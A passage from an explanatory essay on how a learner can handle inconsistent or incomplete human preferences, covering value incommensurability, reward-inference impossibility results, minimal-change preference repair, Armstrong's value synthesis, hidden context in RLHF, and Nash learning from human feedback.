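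The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's version treats outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Good manners and cowardice would presumably pass this test, but the colour of the dean's tie would not. Gustafsson also excludes the dislike of having been exploited, because the chance to keep the contract for free is gone by then. This exclusion is not obviously right, since many people resent being cheated and would give up money to avoid it.

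Any such limit requires a judgement about what people may reasonably care about, so the claim that rational preferences are consistent is not purely a matter of logic. A more modest test is how much extra detail a utility function needs to fit the agent's choices. The dinner guest's function needs one more fact about each apple and then predicts what the guest will do with pears, whereas the function for the candidate who keeps paying the dean may need a separate entry for every payment.

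### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers think that a single utility function is the wrong ideal even for someone with unlimited time to think. Chang argues that two careers can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. *Parity, prospects, and predominance* uses the term for options that a person neither ranks nor is indifferent between. If the clarinet and law careers were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year should make law better, but it may not. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly object that utility functions neglect values that have no common measure. They argue that maximizing expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. They also suggest building AI tools whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit one utility function.

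The usual reply is that people have to choose anyway, and their choices imply trade-offs. Someone who becomes a lawyer for an extra £50,000 a year, but would have played the clarinet if the difference had been £5,000, has put a price on music of between £5,000 and £50,000 a year. These choices do imply a trade-off, but only as a range rather than a single rate, and the person may choose arbitrarily within that range.

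Suppose someone choosing between law and a clarinet career picks law when the clarinet career pays an extra £500, and another time picks the clarinet when law pays an extra £500. If we read both choices as strict preferences, they form a cycle: law beats the clarinet with £500, which beats the clarinet alone, which beats law with £500, which beats law alone. But the person may be unable to rank the careers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that requiring people to state a preference between incomparable options can make a fully rational person look irrational. It adds that AI developers generally collect preference data this way.

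The case for a single rate is strongest when a person makes the same trade-off repeatedly. If someone pays £30 to save an hour on Monday and gives up an equally good hour for £10 on Friday, they end the week with as much free time as before and £20 less. They would do better to use a single price for both decisions, even if they don't believe that an hour has one true price. A choice of career is different, because most people make it only once or twice. Whether they choose music or law, they may never face a second decision that, combined with the first, would cause a similar loss.

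## How can a learner turn inconsistent preferences into one ranking, and what is lost?

The dean's candidate can break the cycle by changing any one of three preferences. To advise the candidate, a learner has to pick which preference to change, and so decide which of the candidate's choices were mistakes.

### Which choices were mistakes?

Behaviour alone can't settle this, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores the available actions, and a planner, which turns the scores into choices. All the agent's biases and errors of reasoning belong to the planner. If someone orders cake instead of fruit every evening, at least three descriptions fit:

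| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Cake scores higher | Choose the highest score |
| Fruit scores higher | Choose the lowest score |
| Both score the same | Order cake whatever the scores |

The first two agents are a rational one with reward R and an anti-rational one with reward −R. They act alike in every situation, because the action that scores lowest under −R scores highest under R. The third agent's planner ignores the scores, so it would fit any reward function. A learner therefore could not rule out any reward function, even if it knew what the person would do in every possible situation.

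In physics this ambiguity is harmless because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, we can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. But someone who orders dinner for the cake eater needs to know whether the person likes cake. If scores run from −1 to 1, serving the wrong dish can lower the person's score by 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, which is the best guarantee available here. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general result, that without assumptions about the planner no strategy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss.

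Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably recover its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The program for the anti-rational agent is about as short as the program for the rational one, because it needs only two extra minus signs. Simplicity also favours a useless function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and that kind of function fits even a falling stone. Its program is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour.

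A realistic account of a person is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what this person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they pay for wine. Their other results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is very short, but they hold for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

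People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational, which they call normative assumptions, and that people didn't learn these from behaviour alone. A learner needs some normative assumptions too. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which choices in Allais's problem were rational, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

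### Assuming a particular bias

One option is to assume that people make particular kinds of mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by, say, 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 counts as $3.44 and the $100 as $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

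In the main example, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. A "naive" person who prefers the café doesn't foresee the temptation, takes the shortest route, and ends up eating donuts. A "sophisticated" person who also prefers the café foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The detour is therefore evidence of both a preference for the café and a weakness for donuts.

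Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the probability of each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and random error, given the person's route. They gave it three trips. Two ended at the donut shop, and one took the long route to the café. The program calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version without discounting inferred that the person preferred donuts, and could explain the third trip only as random error.

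Fifty people also judged the same trips, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven percentage points, this is hardly different from an even split, so the judges' agreement with the program is weak support for it. The trips are also ambiguous in other ways. In another of the experiments, some people thought a person on the long route was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

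The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it considers only a short list of planners, none of which deliberately chooses the worst option. It also treats the person's undiscounted utilities as their real preferences. Many people would agree with that, but someone who thinks donuts are part of a good life could describe the same trips as a healthy eater's occasional relapse into anxiety about food.

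### An agent that is still learning

A person's early choices can also conflict with later ones because the person was still learning what they liked. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only the choices of such a person, for example a viewer trying out different kinds of film. What the observer can infer depends on how the viewer learns.

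Suppose first that the viewer's average loss per film, compared with always watching the best kind, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well just by guessing that the viewer's latest choice is the best kind. But the observer can't always work out how much the viewer likes each kind. A viewer who settles on thrillers leaves almost no evidence about whether comedies are nearly as good or much worse.

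Now suppose the viewer never stops making random errors but makes large errors less often than small ones. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βr), where r is its estimated reward and β measures how reliably the viewer picks the better option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the viewer's estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the viewer makes each choice. If β = 1 and the viewer's choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, the reward for thrillers is higher than for comedies by ln 2, or 0.69, and the reward for comedies is higher than for documentaries by ln 3, or 1.10. The observer has to know β and the sum of the rewards, because the observer can infer only the differences between rewards, multiplied by β, from the choices alone.

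Both models assume that the viewer's choices get better by the viewer's own standards, which again rules out an agent who seeks the worst option. That assumption seems mild for films but is less convincing for cigarettes, where the choices people settle into may be the ones they most regret.

### Repair by fewest changes

A learner with no theory about the person's biases might assume only that mistakes are rare. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by niplav, bases a method on this assumption. The learner chooses the complete ranking that requires the fewest changes to the recorded comparisons. Adding or removing a comparison counts as one change, so reversing one counts as two.

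Take the two kinds of fruit and two kinds of dairy again, this time with the following record:

- Yogurt over cheese.
- Cheese over apples, and cheese over pears.
- Apples over yogurt, and pears over yogurt.
- No comparison between apples and pears.

The record contains two cycles. One runs from yogurt to cheese to apples and back to yogurt, and the other does the same through pears. We can repair it in two steps:

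1. Remove the smallest set of comparisons that breaks every cycle. Here it is enough to remove yogurt over cheese, the only comparison in both cycles.
2. Rank the options from the top down in every way that agrees with what remains. Cheese must come first and yogurt last, but apples and pears can go in either order.

This gives two rankings, cheese > apples > pears > yogurt and cheese > pears > apples > yogurt. Each takes three changes: removing the preference for yogurt over cheese, adding the reverse preference, and adding a preference between apples and pears.

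niplav proves that these two steps always find exactly the rankings with the fewest changes. This is because all complete rankings of the same options contain the same number of comparisons, N. If the record has E comparisons and we remove r of them, we must add N − E + r to complete the ranking. The total is N − E + 2r, so removing as few as possible also minimizes the total. Here N = 6, E = 5 and r = 1, which gives three.

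The first step is the hard one. Breaking cycles one at a time can waste changes. If we had started with the apple cycle and removed the preference for apples over yogurt, we would still have needed to break the pear cycle. Trying every ranking works for four options, which have only 24 rankings, but ten options have more than 3.6 million. niplav shows that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every record, and a fast one would also solve a large class of other problems that seem intractable. The proof uses Slater's problem, which is to find the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences in a record with one strict preference for every pair. Since each reversal counts as two changes, any fast method for finding niplav's repairs would also solve Slater's problem. Finding just one of the tied repairs is equally hard.

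Ties become more common as the number of options grows. Across all possible records, the average number of tied repairs is 2.6 for three options, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five. In random samples, it was 18 for six options and 36 for seven. Only 3.6% of the sampled records with seven options had a single best repair. However, each pair in these records is equally likely to be unranked, ranked both ways, ranked in one direction or ranked in the other. Many of the ties come from pairs that are unranked or ranked both ways, and would occur even without longer cycles. A record from someone who has compared nearly everything would have fewer ties.

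### Do consistent subsets survive?

Both repaired rankings of the four foods put cheese above yogurt, although the person prefers yogurt to cheese and had no conflict within dairy. The method reversed this preference because doing so was the smallest change that reconciled dairy with fruit. HodgeRank, the least-squares method for networks of comparisons, also puts cheese above yogurt. If each preference has a margin of 1, cheese scores 1/4, both fruits score 0 and yogurt scores −1/4.

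niplav tested how often this happens. A consistent subset, for this purpose, is a group of options that the person has ranked completely and without cycles, and that would lose this property if we added any other option. The four-food record has five of them, one for each ranked pair, and four survive. The table shows how often such subsets survive on average, counting partial survival when tied repairs disagree, and the share of records in which all of them always do:

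| Options | Average survival, fewest changes | Average survival, HodgeRank | All survive, fewest changes | All survive, HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 94.4% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 80.1% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 87.9% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 93.2% | 83.1% | 69.3% | 63.9% |
| 10 | not tested | 70.1% | not tested | 32.6% |

For four and five options, niplav's raw counts for the fewest-changes method don't match the percentages, so the rows for six and seven options are a safer basis for comparison. In those rows, fewest changes scores higher than HodgeRank, even though the test is lenient towards HodgeRank: if it ties two options that the person had strictly ranked, the test counts their order as preserved. In a cycle of three options, for example, HodgeRank ties all three and gets a perfect score. The fewest-changes method has three equally small repairs to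 choose from, and each scores lower because it reverses one pair.

HodgeRank is fast because it only has to solve a set of linear equations, and it always returns one ranking, although that ranking may contain ties. Searching for the ranking that requires the fewest changes to the learner's preferences is practical for a few important options, but probably not for thousands of products.

No single ranking can preserve every consistent subset, so niplav asks whether a method could return several rankings so that each subset is preserved in at least one. It could, but sometimes only with a huge number of rankings. Suppose a person has ten groups of three options, prefers everything in an earlier group to everything in a later one, and has a cycle within each group. Choosing one pair from each group gives a consistent subset, and there are 3¹⁰ ways to choose. A ranking can agree with at most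 two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2¹⁰ of these subsets. Preserving them all therefore takes at least 1.5¹⁰ rankings, which is at least 58 for these 30 options. With 60 options, it would take more than 3,300.

If a person prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, niplav proves that repairing their preferences with the fewest changes always keeps that group on top. If a ranking placed one of the group's options below an outside option, moving it back above the outside options would reduce the number of changes. niplav conjectures that HodgeRank also keeps the group on top, after checking every preference record with up to five options and random ones with up to 13.

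A learner can also protect a preference by counting its reversal as a larger change. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft of niplav's work, acknowledges that the right repair depends on how we measure the size of a change. If reversing yogurt over cheese counts as much as reversing three other preferences, the best repairs keep it and reverse two others, one in each cycle. But six rankings now tie instead of two, and either apples, pears or yogurt comes first, depending on the ranking.

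These methods are for options the person gets for certain. niplav didn't find a satisfactory way to repair preferences over gambles. For example, a person might prefer an apple to a pear, but prefer a 40% chance of an apple and a 60% chance of a pear to a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of a pear. The first preference implies a positive margin between apple and pear, and the second implies a negative one, so a network with one margin per pair can't represent the conflict.

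### Building a utility function from partial preferences

A comment on niplav's draft suggests using people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, to decide which changes to penalize heavily. For example, someone might wish they cared less about status. Meta-preferences are central to Stuart Armstrong's *A theory of human values* (2019) and to the research agenda he published a few months later.

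Armstrong starts from what people think instead of what they do. A partial preference is a judgement within a person's own mental model that one thing is better than another, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor" or "that was a foolish thing to do". His result with Mindermann doesn't apply to such judgements, because it concerns only behaviour. But deciding that they are what the person wants is itself a normative assumption. The proposal then has four steps:

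1. Collect partial preferences that the person has, or would have, in ordinary situations. Discard any that appear only under pressure such as drugs or manipulation.
2. Give each one a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it.
3. Use the person's meta-preferences to raise or lower these weights, and in some cases to change the method of combining them.
4. Combine the weighted preferences into one utility function.

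Suppose someone's craving for donuts has a weight of 3 and their wish to eat healthily has a weight of 2. If we add up the weights for each option, a donut shop beats a healthy café by 3 to 2. If the person also wants to be less ruled by cravings, and this halves the weight of the craving, the café wins by 2 to 1.5. Adding weights can't produce a cycle of preferences, and it avoids Arrow's theorem by using the strength of each preference. However, someone still has to find a common unit for cravings and health.

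For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests using a smooth minimum instead of a sum. This formula stays close to the lowest score. Someone who scores 9 for generosity and 1 for honesty has the same total as someone who scores 5 for both, but a much lower minimum. He describes the choice of formulas as somewhat arbitrary, along with the weight a meta-preference needs before it can change the method. He hopes that a reasonable starting design will let the person's own meta-preferences correct the rest.

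Armstrong argues for aiming at a utility function, even though people don't have one, because utility functions are easier to apply in new situations and less likely to change over time. He also argues that events are likely to push an agent without one into adopting one, so it is better to begin with an adequate function than to leave the result to chance. That argument is strongest for cyclic preferences. With Petersen's planning rule, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses without settling on one function in advance.

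### Objections from Wei Dai and Charlie Steiner

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, objected that the proposal assumes a position in metaethics. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, maximizing a function built from people's present preferences might devote only a small fraction of the world's resources to what matters. He also thought many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that competition to build AI could lock these in before anyone had worked out how to answer such philosophical questions.

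Armstrong replied that he would defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but he thought this very unlikely. When a person's meta-preferences are bad, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This may prevent some disasters, but somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are bad, and if the designers do, the utility function reflects their values as well as the person's.

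Wei Dai then asked whether the system would also have to learn how to do philosophy if someone, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, wants to discover their values by doing philosophy. Armstrong answered that the system would probably produce something MacAskill could understand but would find rather ad hoc. Armstrong considered this acceptable because he was aiming for an adequate outcome and didn't believe an optimal one exists.

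In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner is sympathetic to the project but doubts its design. He compares the design to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand for years before larger models with few hand-designed parts did better. He suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden in the first step, because a learner needs to know both what a person prefers and which mental model they had in mind. He also distrusts the third step, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

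Steiner's deeper worry is that a learner may describe a person at the wrong level. A system trained only to predict people might describe them in terms of biology, and he joked that it could conclude that "Charlie wants to emit CO2". The right level matters most in new situations. Wanting to be healthy and wanting to keep one's present organs lead to the same behaviour today, but if a machine could replace an organ, someone with the first wish might gladly accept it and someone with the second would not. Armstrong later worked on a version of this problem, which he calls concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

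If people don't have complete preferences, a learner has no true set to check its answer against. Armstrong accepts this, and it is one reason he speaks of synthesizing or constructing a utility function instead of learning it. His view makes it hard to say when a synthesis has gone wrong, unless the person would clearly reject the result. For example, if the learner had accounted for the wish to be less ruled by cravings by cutting the donut weight by a fifth instead of a half, the donut shop would have won by 2.4 to 2. Either cut is equally defensible, so two designers could send the same person to different places for lunch.

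## What can a learner do without forcing one ranking?

The two designers would choose different lunches because each had to turn conflicting wishes into one number per option. A learner can instead keep some of the conflict, for example by leaving some options unranked or by fitting a different utility function to each context. These methods address a problem that is clearest when a learner fits one function to choices from many contexts without recording the contexts.

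### One reward for many contexts

Developers of AI chatbots routinely use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model that gives each response a number, which puts all the responses in one ranking. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made the comparison, what instructions they received or the day of the week.

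If the learner fits the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards rank options by Borda count, which here means an option's average win rate against the other options. This result assumes unlimited data that cover all pairs equally, and a separate reward for each option. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Options with higher rewards have more predicted wins, so they also have more actual wins.

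This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three types of reader, who want summaries of different lengths. The same numbers could describe one reader on three equally common kinds of day:

| Day | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Research | 0 | 1 | 4 |
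| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Suppose the reader always picks the better summary for that day, and picks at random if two tie. The medium summary beats the short one on research days and ordinary days, and it beats the long one on busy days and ordinary days. It therefore wins two thirds of its comparisons, while each of the others wins 42%. The reward model ranks it first, although it has the lowest average utility.

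A good fit does not show that the learned ranking is right. Rewards of 0.69 for the medium summary and 0 for the others reproduce all three choice rates exactly. Someone who had those utilities every day but made random errors would choose at the same rates, and the medium summary would be best for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons.

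Under mild conditions, hidden context doesn't harm the ranking if it only adds random noise with the same distribution for every option. It matters when some options depend on context more than others. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a chatbot advises students about college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Ranking by average utility would give more weight to the poorer students, who need the grants badly, but also to anyone else with extreme preferences.

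An option's Borda count also depends on what people compare it with. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys and simulated comparisons between the possible answers. By changing how often each answer appeared, they could change the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a similar problem. A chatbot may write many paraphrases of one answer, and each counts as a separate option that other answers are compared with. Developers can give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but they first have to define resemblance.

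### A range of utilities for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a remedy. It estimates a range of possible utilities for each option. One version fits a mean and a variance, as Mazeika and colleagues did for language models' choices. A wide distribution suggests that the option's value depends on something the learner hasn't recorded.

The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses. In half of the data, people had picked the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the reward models' input didn't include which half a comparison came from. When the researchers trained the mean-and-variance version on one half alone, differences between responses explained 89% or 77% of the variation in utility, depending on the half. When they trained it on both halves together, the figure fell to 53%, so the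 method had detected that information was missing.

The researchers then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Two distributional models did slightly worse, at 31% and 32%, when the researchers compared the averages of their distributions. When they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead, the rates fell to 20% and 13%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. The improvement therefore came from avoiding responses whose value was uncertain.

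The method treats the utilities of two options as independent draws, although both depend on the same context. As a result, it can't always identify which options the context affects. For the three summaries, it could fit the choice rates perfectly by assigning nearly all the variation to the medium summary, whose utility never changes.

Later work shows that linking comparisons made by the same person can help. If the reader in the table compares medium with short and medium with long on the same day, they never reject the medium summary both times. Someone with fixed utilities and independent random errors would do so one ninth of the time. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, and correct the training for that variation. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough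 to recover the whole distribution of types in a population. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for asking about three responses at a time.

### Keeping only agreed comparisons

A more cautious learner could keep only the comparisons that hold in every context. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines a relation P\* for this purpose. Roughly, x P\* y holds if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on the menu.

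Suppose a shopper ranks four foods differently depending on the yogurt's label, and always picks the highest-ranked food available:

| Label | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| "90% fat-free" | Apple, yogurt, pear, cheese |
| "10% fat" | Apple, pear, yogurt, cheese |

P\* ranks the apple first and the cheese last, but doesn't rank the pear and the yogurt against each other. An adviser can recommend the apple without deciding which label produces the shopper's real preferences. If the apples run out, the adviser can only recommend avoiding the cheese.

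Bernheim and Rangel show that P\* has no cycles under weak assumptions. If x P\* y, y P\* z and z P\* x, a person could never choose anything from a menu of exactly these three options, because each would always lose to another. As long as people choose something from every menu, such a cycle can't occur.

P\* isn't always transitive, though. Suppose someone picks the apple over the loaf, the loaf over the cheese and the cheese over the apple, but picks the apple when all three are available. Then apple P\* loaf and loaf P\* cheese, but P\* doesn't rank the apple against the cheese, because each was chosen once when both were available. The only complete ranking that agrees with P\* puts the apple above the cheese, but the person chose the cheese when offered just those two.

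The main objection is that P\* may rank too little to be useful. Observing more frames can only remove comparisons. If a third frame led the shopper to choose cheese over everything else, P\* would no longer rank cheese against any other food. A single mistaken choice has the same effect. Someone who picks the wrong option 1% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 choices, so a longer record may leave almost nothing ranked.

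Bernheim and Rangel accept that P\* is "not universally discerning", but prove that no other criterion ranks more without overruling some choice. They suggest refining it, and a learner might, for example, discard choices made by people who misread the label. That requires judging which choices were mistakes, and behaviour alone can't settle this. P\* also keeps any mistake that people make in every frame.

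A single reward model can preserve agreed comparisons too. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider people with different goals who all put avoiding danger first. They prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted reward ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one. But where people disagree, the reward may reflect the preferences of whoever supplied the most data. With three options, their result implies that a context supplying more than two thirds of the data determines the entire ranking.

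A reward model that is too simple can misrank two responses even when everyone agrees which is better. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The weights that best fit most comparisons may get the unanimous one wrong.

### Keeping a set of utility functions

Instead of discarding disputed comparisons, a learner can keep several utility functions. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without completeness. Suppose someone's preferences over gambles on finitely many prizes are transitive, satisfy independence, rank every gamble as at least as good as itself, and are continuous in the sense that rankings survive when we take limits. Then there is a set of utility functions such that

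L ≽ M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as much expected utility as M.

Independence implies that whether L is preferred to M depends only on the direction of the change in probabilities from M to L. The directions that count as improvements form a convex cone, and continuity means the cone includes its boundary. Every such cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function. If the preferences are complete, one half-space is enough, which gives the original theorem.

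For the fruit and dairy gambles, the set would contain every combination of the fruit function u with a rescaled dairy function av + b. Some of these combinations rank an apple above a yogurt and others rank it below, so a learner who has to choose needs another rule.

Suppose a learner has two utility functions for someone's lunch, one for days when they are in a hurry and one for days when they aren't, and doesn't know which kind of day it is. The regret of an option is how far its utility falls below that of the best option for the day:

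| Lunch | Hurried | Relaxed | Lowest utility | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich shop | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Noodle bar | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Restaurant | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Canteen | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Unanimity rules out only the canteen, because the noodle bar beats it on both kinds of day. The other three rules each pick a different place. The restaurant has the best worst case, the noodle bar has the smallest maximum regret, and the sandwich shop has the highest average.

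Which lunch is best on average depends on the weights. The sandwich shop is best if the chance of a hurried day is above 5/11, and the restaurant is best if it is below. The noodle bar is never best on average, because a coin toss between the other two has an expected utility of 7 on hurried days, which equals the noodle bar's, and 3.5 on relaxed days, which is higher. If the learner can toss a coin, unanimity therefore rules out the noodle bar too, although it minimizes regret among the four lunches.

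Regret has another drawback. If the restaurant closes, the sandwich shop's largest regret falls from 5 to 2, and the shop replaces the noodle bar as the least regrettable choice, even though neither has changed.

All three rules also depend on how the learner scales the two functions, just as the jobs' total scores depended on the units for pay. For example, adding 4 to every relaxed score leaves the preferences unchanged but gives the noodle bar, instead of the restaurant, the best worst case. Of the four rules, only unanimity needs no common scale. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) takes a similar approach with groups of people. It looks for systems, such as chatbots, for which no alternative would be better for one group without being worse for another.

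Shirali and colleagues argue for weighted averages because people's choices don't determine the zero of their utility scales. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages rank options the same way wherever the zeros are set. This excludes the worst-case rule. They take the units of utility from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats more consistent choices as evidence of stronger preferences. But someone who cares little about the outcome may still choose consistently because the options are easy to tell apart.

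### Making context an input

If the learner can observe the context, it may not need such a rule. A reward model that takes the kind of day as an input would give the reader a short summary on busy days, a long one on research days and a medium one otherwise. The reader's average utility would then be 3, compared with 1 if they always got the medium summary.

*AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgements about humanitarian aid, has several sets of weights and uses observed features of the situation to determine how much each set counts. When nobody has recorded the relevant differences between users, a learner can try to infer them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) estimates a hidden variable for each user and makes the reward depend on it.

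Preferences may still vary within a context. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) describes a method that predicts a distribution of preferences for each context. In a simulated ride service, drivers sometimes ignored the recommended route and took one they preferred. The service used the predicted distributions to assign drivers to passengers. Its error in predicting the resulting travel costs was 1.6 to 25 times smaller than with leading alternative methods. Real drivers may be harder to predict than the simulated ones, whose preferences followed a fixed formula.

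It is harder to decide which context's preferences should apply to a new choice. If the reader orders Monday's summaries on a quiet Sunday, the learner should probably use their preferences for Monday. But if a shop sells yogurt with no fat label, neither of the shopper's two rankings clearly applies. A shop that designs its own labels can choose which ranking the shopper will have. Even if a model accurately predicts choices under both labels, the shop can't determine from it which choice is better for the shopper.

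Adding contexts also makes it easier to explain choices after the fact. In 2002 the economists Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler studied how many rankings it takes to explain someone's choices if each menu can activate a different one. One ranking per option is always enough, because each ranking can have a different option at the top, and each menu can activate the ranking topped by the option the person chose. They proved that n options never need more than n − 1 rankings.

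For example, two rankings explain the cycle of apple, loaf and cheese. The ranking apple, loaf, cheese covers two of the three pairs, and a ranking with cheese first covers the other. With ten options there are 1,013 menus of two or more, and nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices from them, so a learner who needs nine has learned nothing about the person. Two rankings that fitted all 1,013 choices would be much stronger evidence, especially if the learner could tell which ranking applied from something observable in advance, such as the day of the week.

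### Accepting cycles

A learner can also predict the winner of each pair directly, without giving each option its own score. This kind of preference model takes two options and estimates the probability that a person will choose the first, so it can represent cycles. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use one to train language models.

Because a cycle has no best option, a learner can look for a mixture of options instead. Let π and π′ be two ways of choosing options at random, and let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that people prefer an option drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The learner looks for the π that maximizes the smallest value of P(π ≻ π′) over all possible π′. This π is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each propose an option and the player whose option people prefer wins. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that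 it wins at least half the time against any alternative. Language models can produce far too many responses to list, so Munos and colleagues approximate this π by training the model against a blend of its current and original versions.

Suppose a careers website shows each visitor one job. A third of its visitors rank jobs by pay, a third by interest and a third by location, and the site can't tell them apart. As before, the bank beats the laboratory, the laboratory beats the school and the school beats the bank, each with two thirds of the visitors. If the site always showed the bank, two thirds of visitors would prefer the school. If it shows each job a third of the time, the bank's chance of winning against a job drawn from this mixture is

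(1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2,

where the terms are its chances against itself, the laboratory and the school. The same is true of the other two jobs, so none of them beats the mixture.

Now suppose 20% of visitors care about pay, 40% about interest and 40% about location. Then 60% prefer the bank to the laboratory, 60% prefer the laboratory to the school, and 80% prefer the school to the bank. In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the site should show the bank 20% of the time, the laboratory 60% and the school 20%. A reward model would rank the school first because the school has the highest Borda count, although 60% of visitors prefer the laboratory to the school.

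Munos and colleagues argue that mixtures reflect the diversity of people's preferences better than a single winner does. They also point out that a tiny change in group sizes can switch a reward model from one option to another, but changes the mixture only slightly. But the mixture doesn't give each group its proportional share. Equal numbers of visitors care about interest and about location, yet the first group's favourite appears three times as often as the second's.

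Halpern and colleagues discuss a result about how much average utility a learner can lose by seeing only comparisons. The result assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the learner sees one comparison per person. When people choose reliably, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee, and the worst case for an ordinary reward model is at least about twice as bad. But Nash learning doesn't solve the problem of hidden context. The medium summary beats both others, so Nash learning would also choose it every time.

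A mixture makes more sense for a group than for one person. On the website, every visitor has a consistent ranking, and the cycle comes only from combining their rankings. Different visitors see different jobs, so each group's favourite appears some of the time. But someone with cyclic preferences who has to take a single job gets the one the lottery picks and will then prefer another, so the dean could still charge them for changing contracts. Mixing is more reasonable for repeated choices with low stakes, such as lunch. Even then, a learner that observes a cycle in one person's choices should first check for noise or an unrecorded context, because the evidence for stable cycles in individuals is weak.

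### Asking more questions

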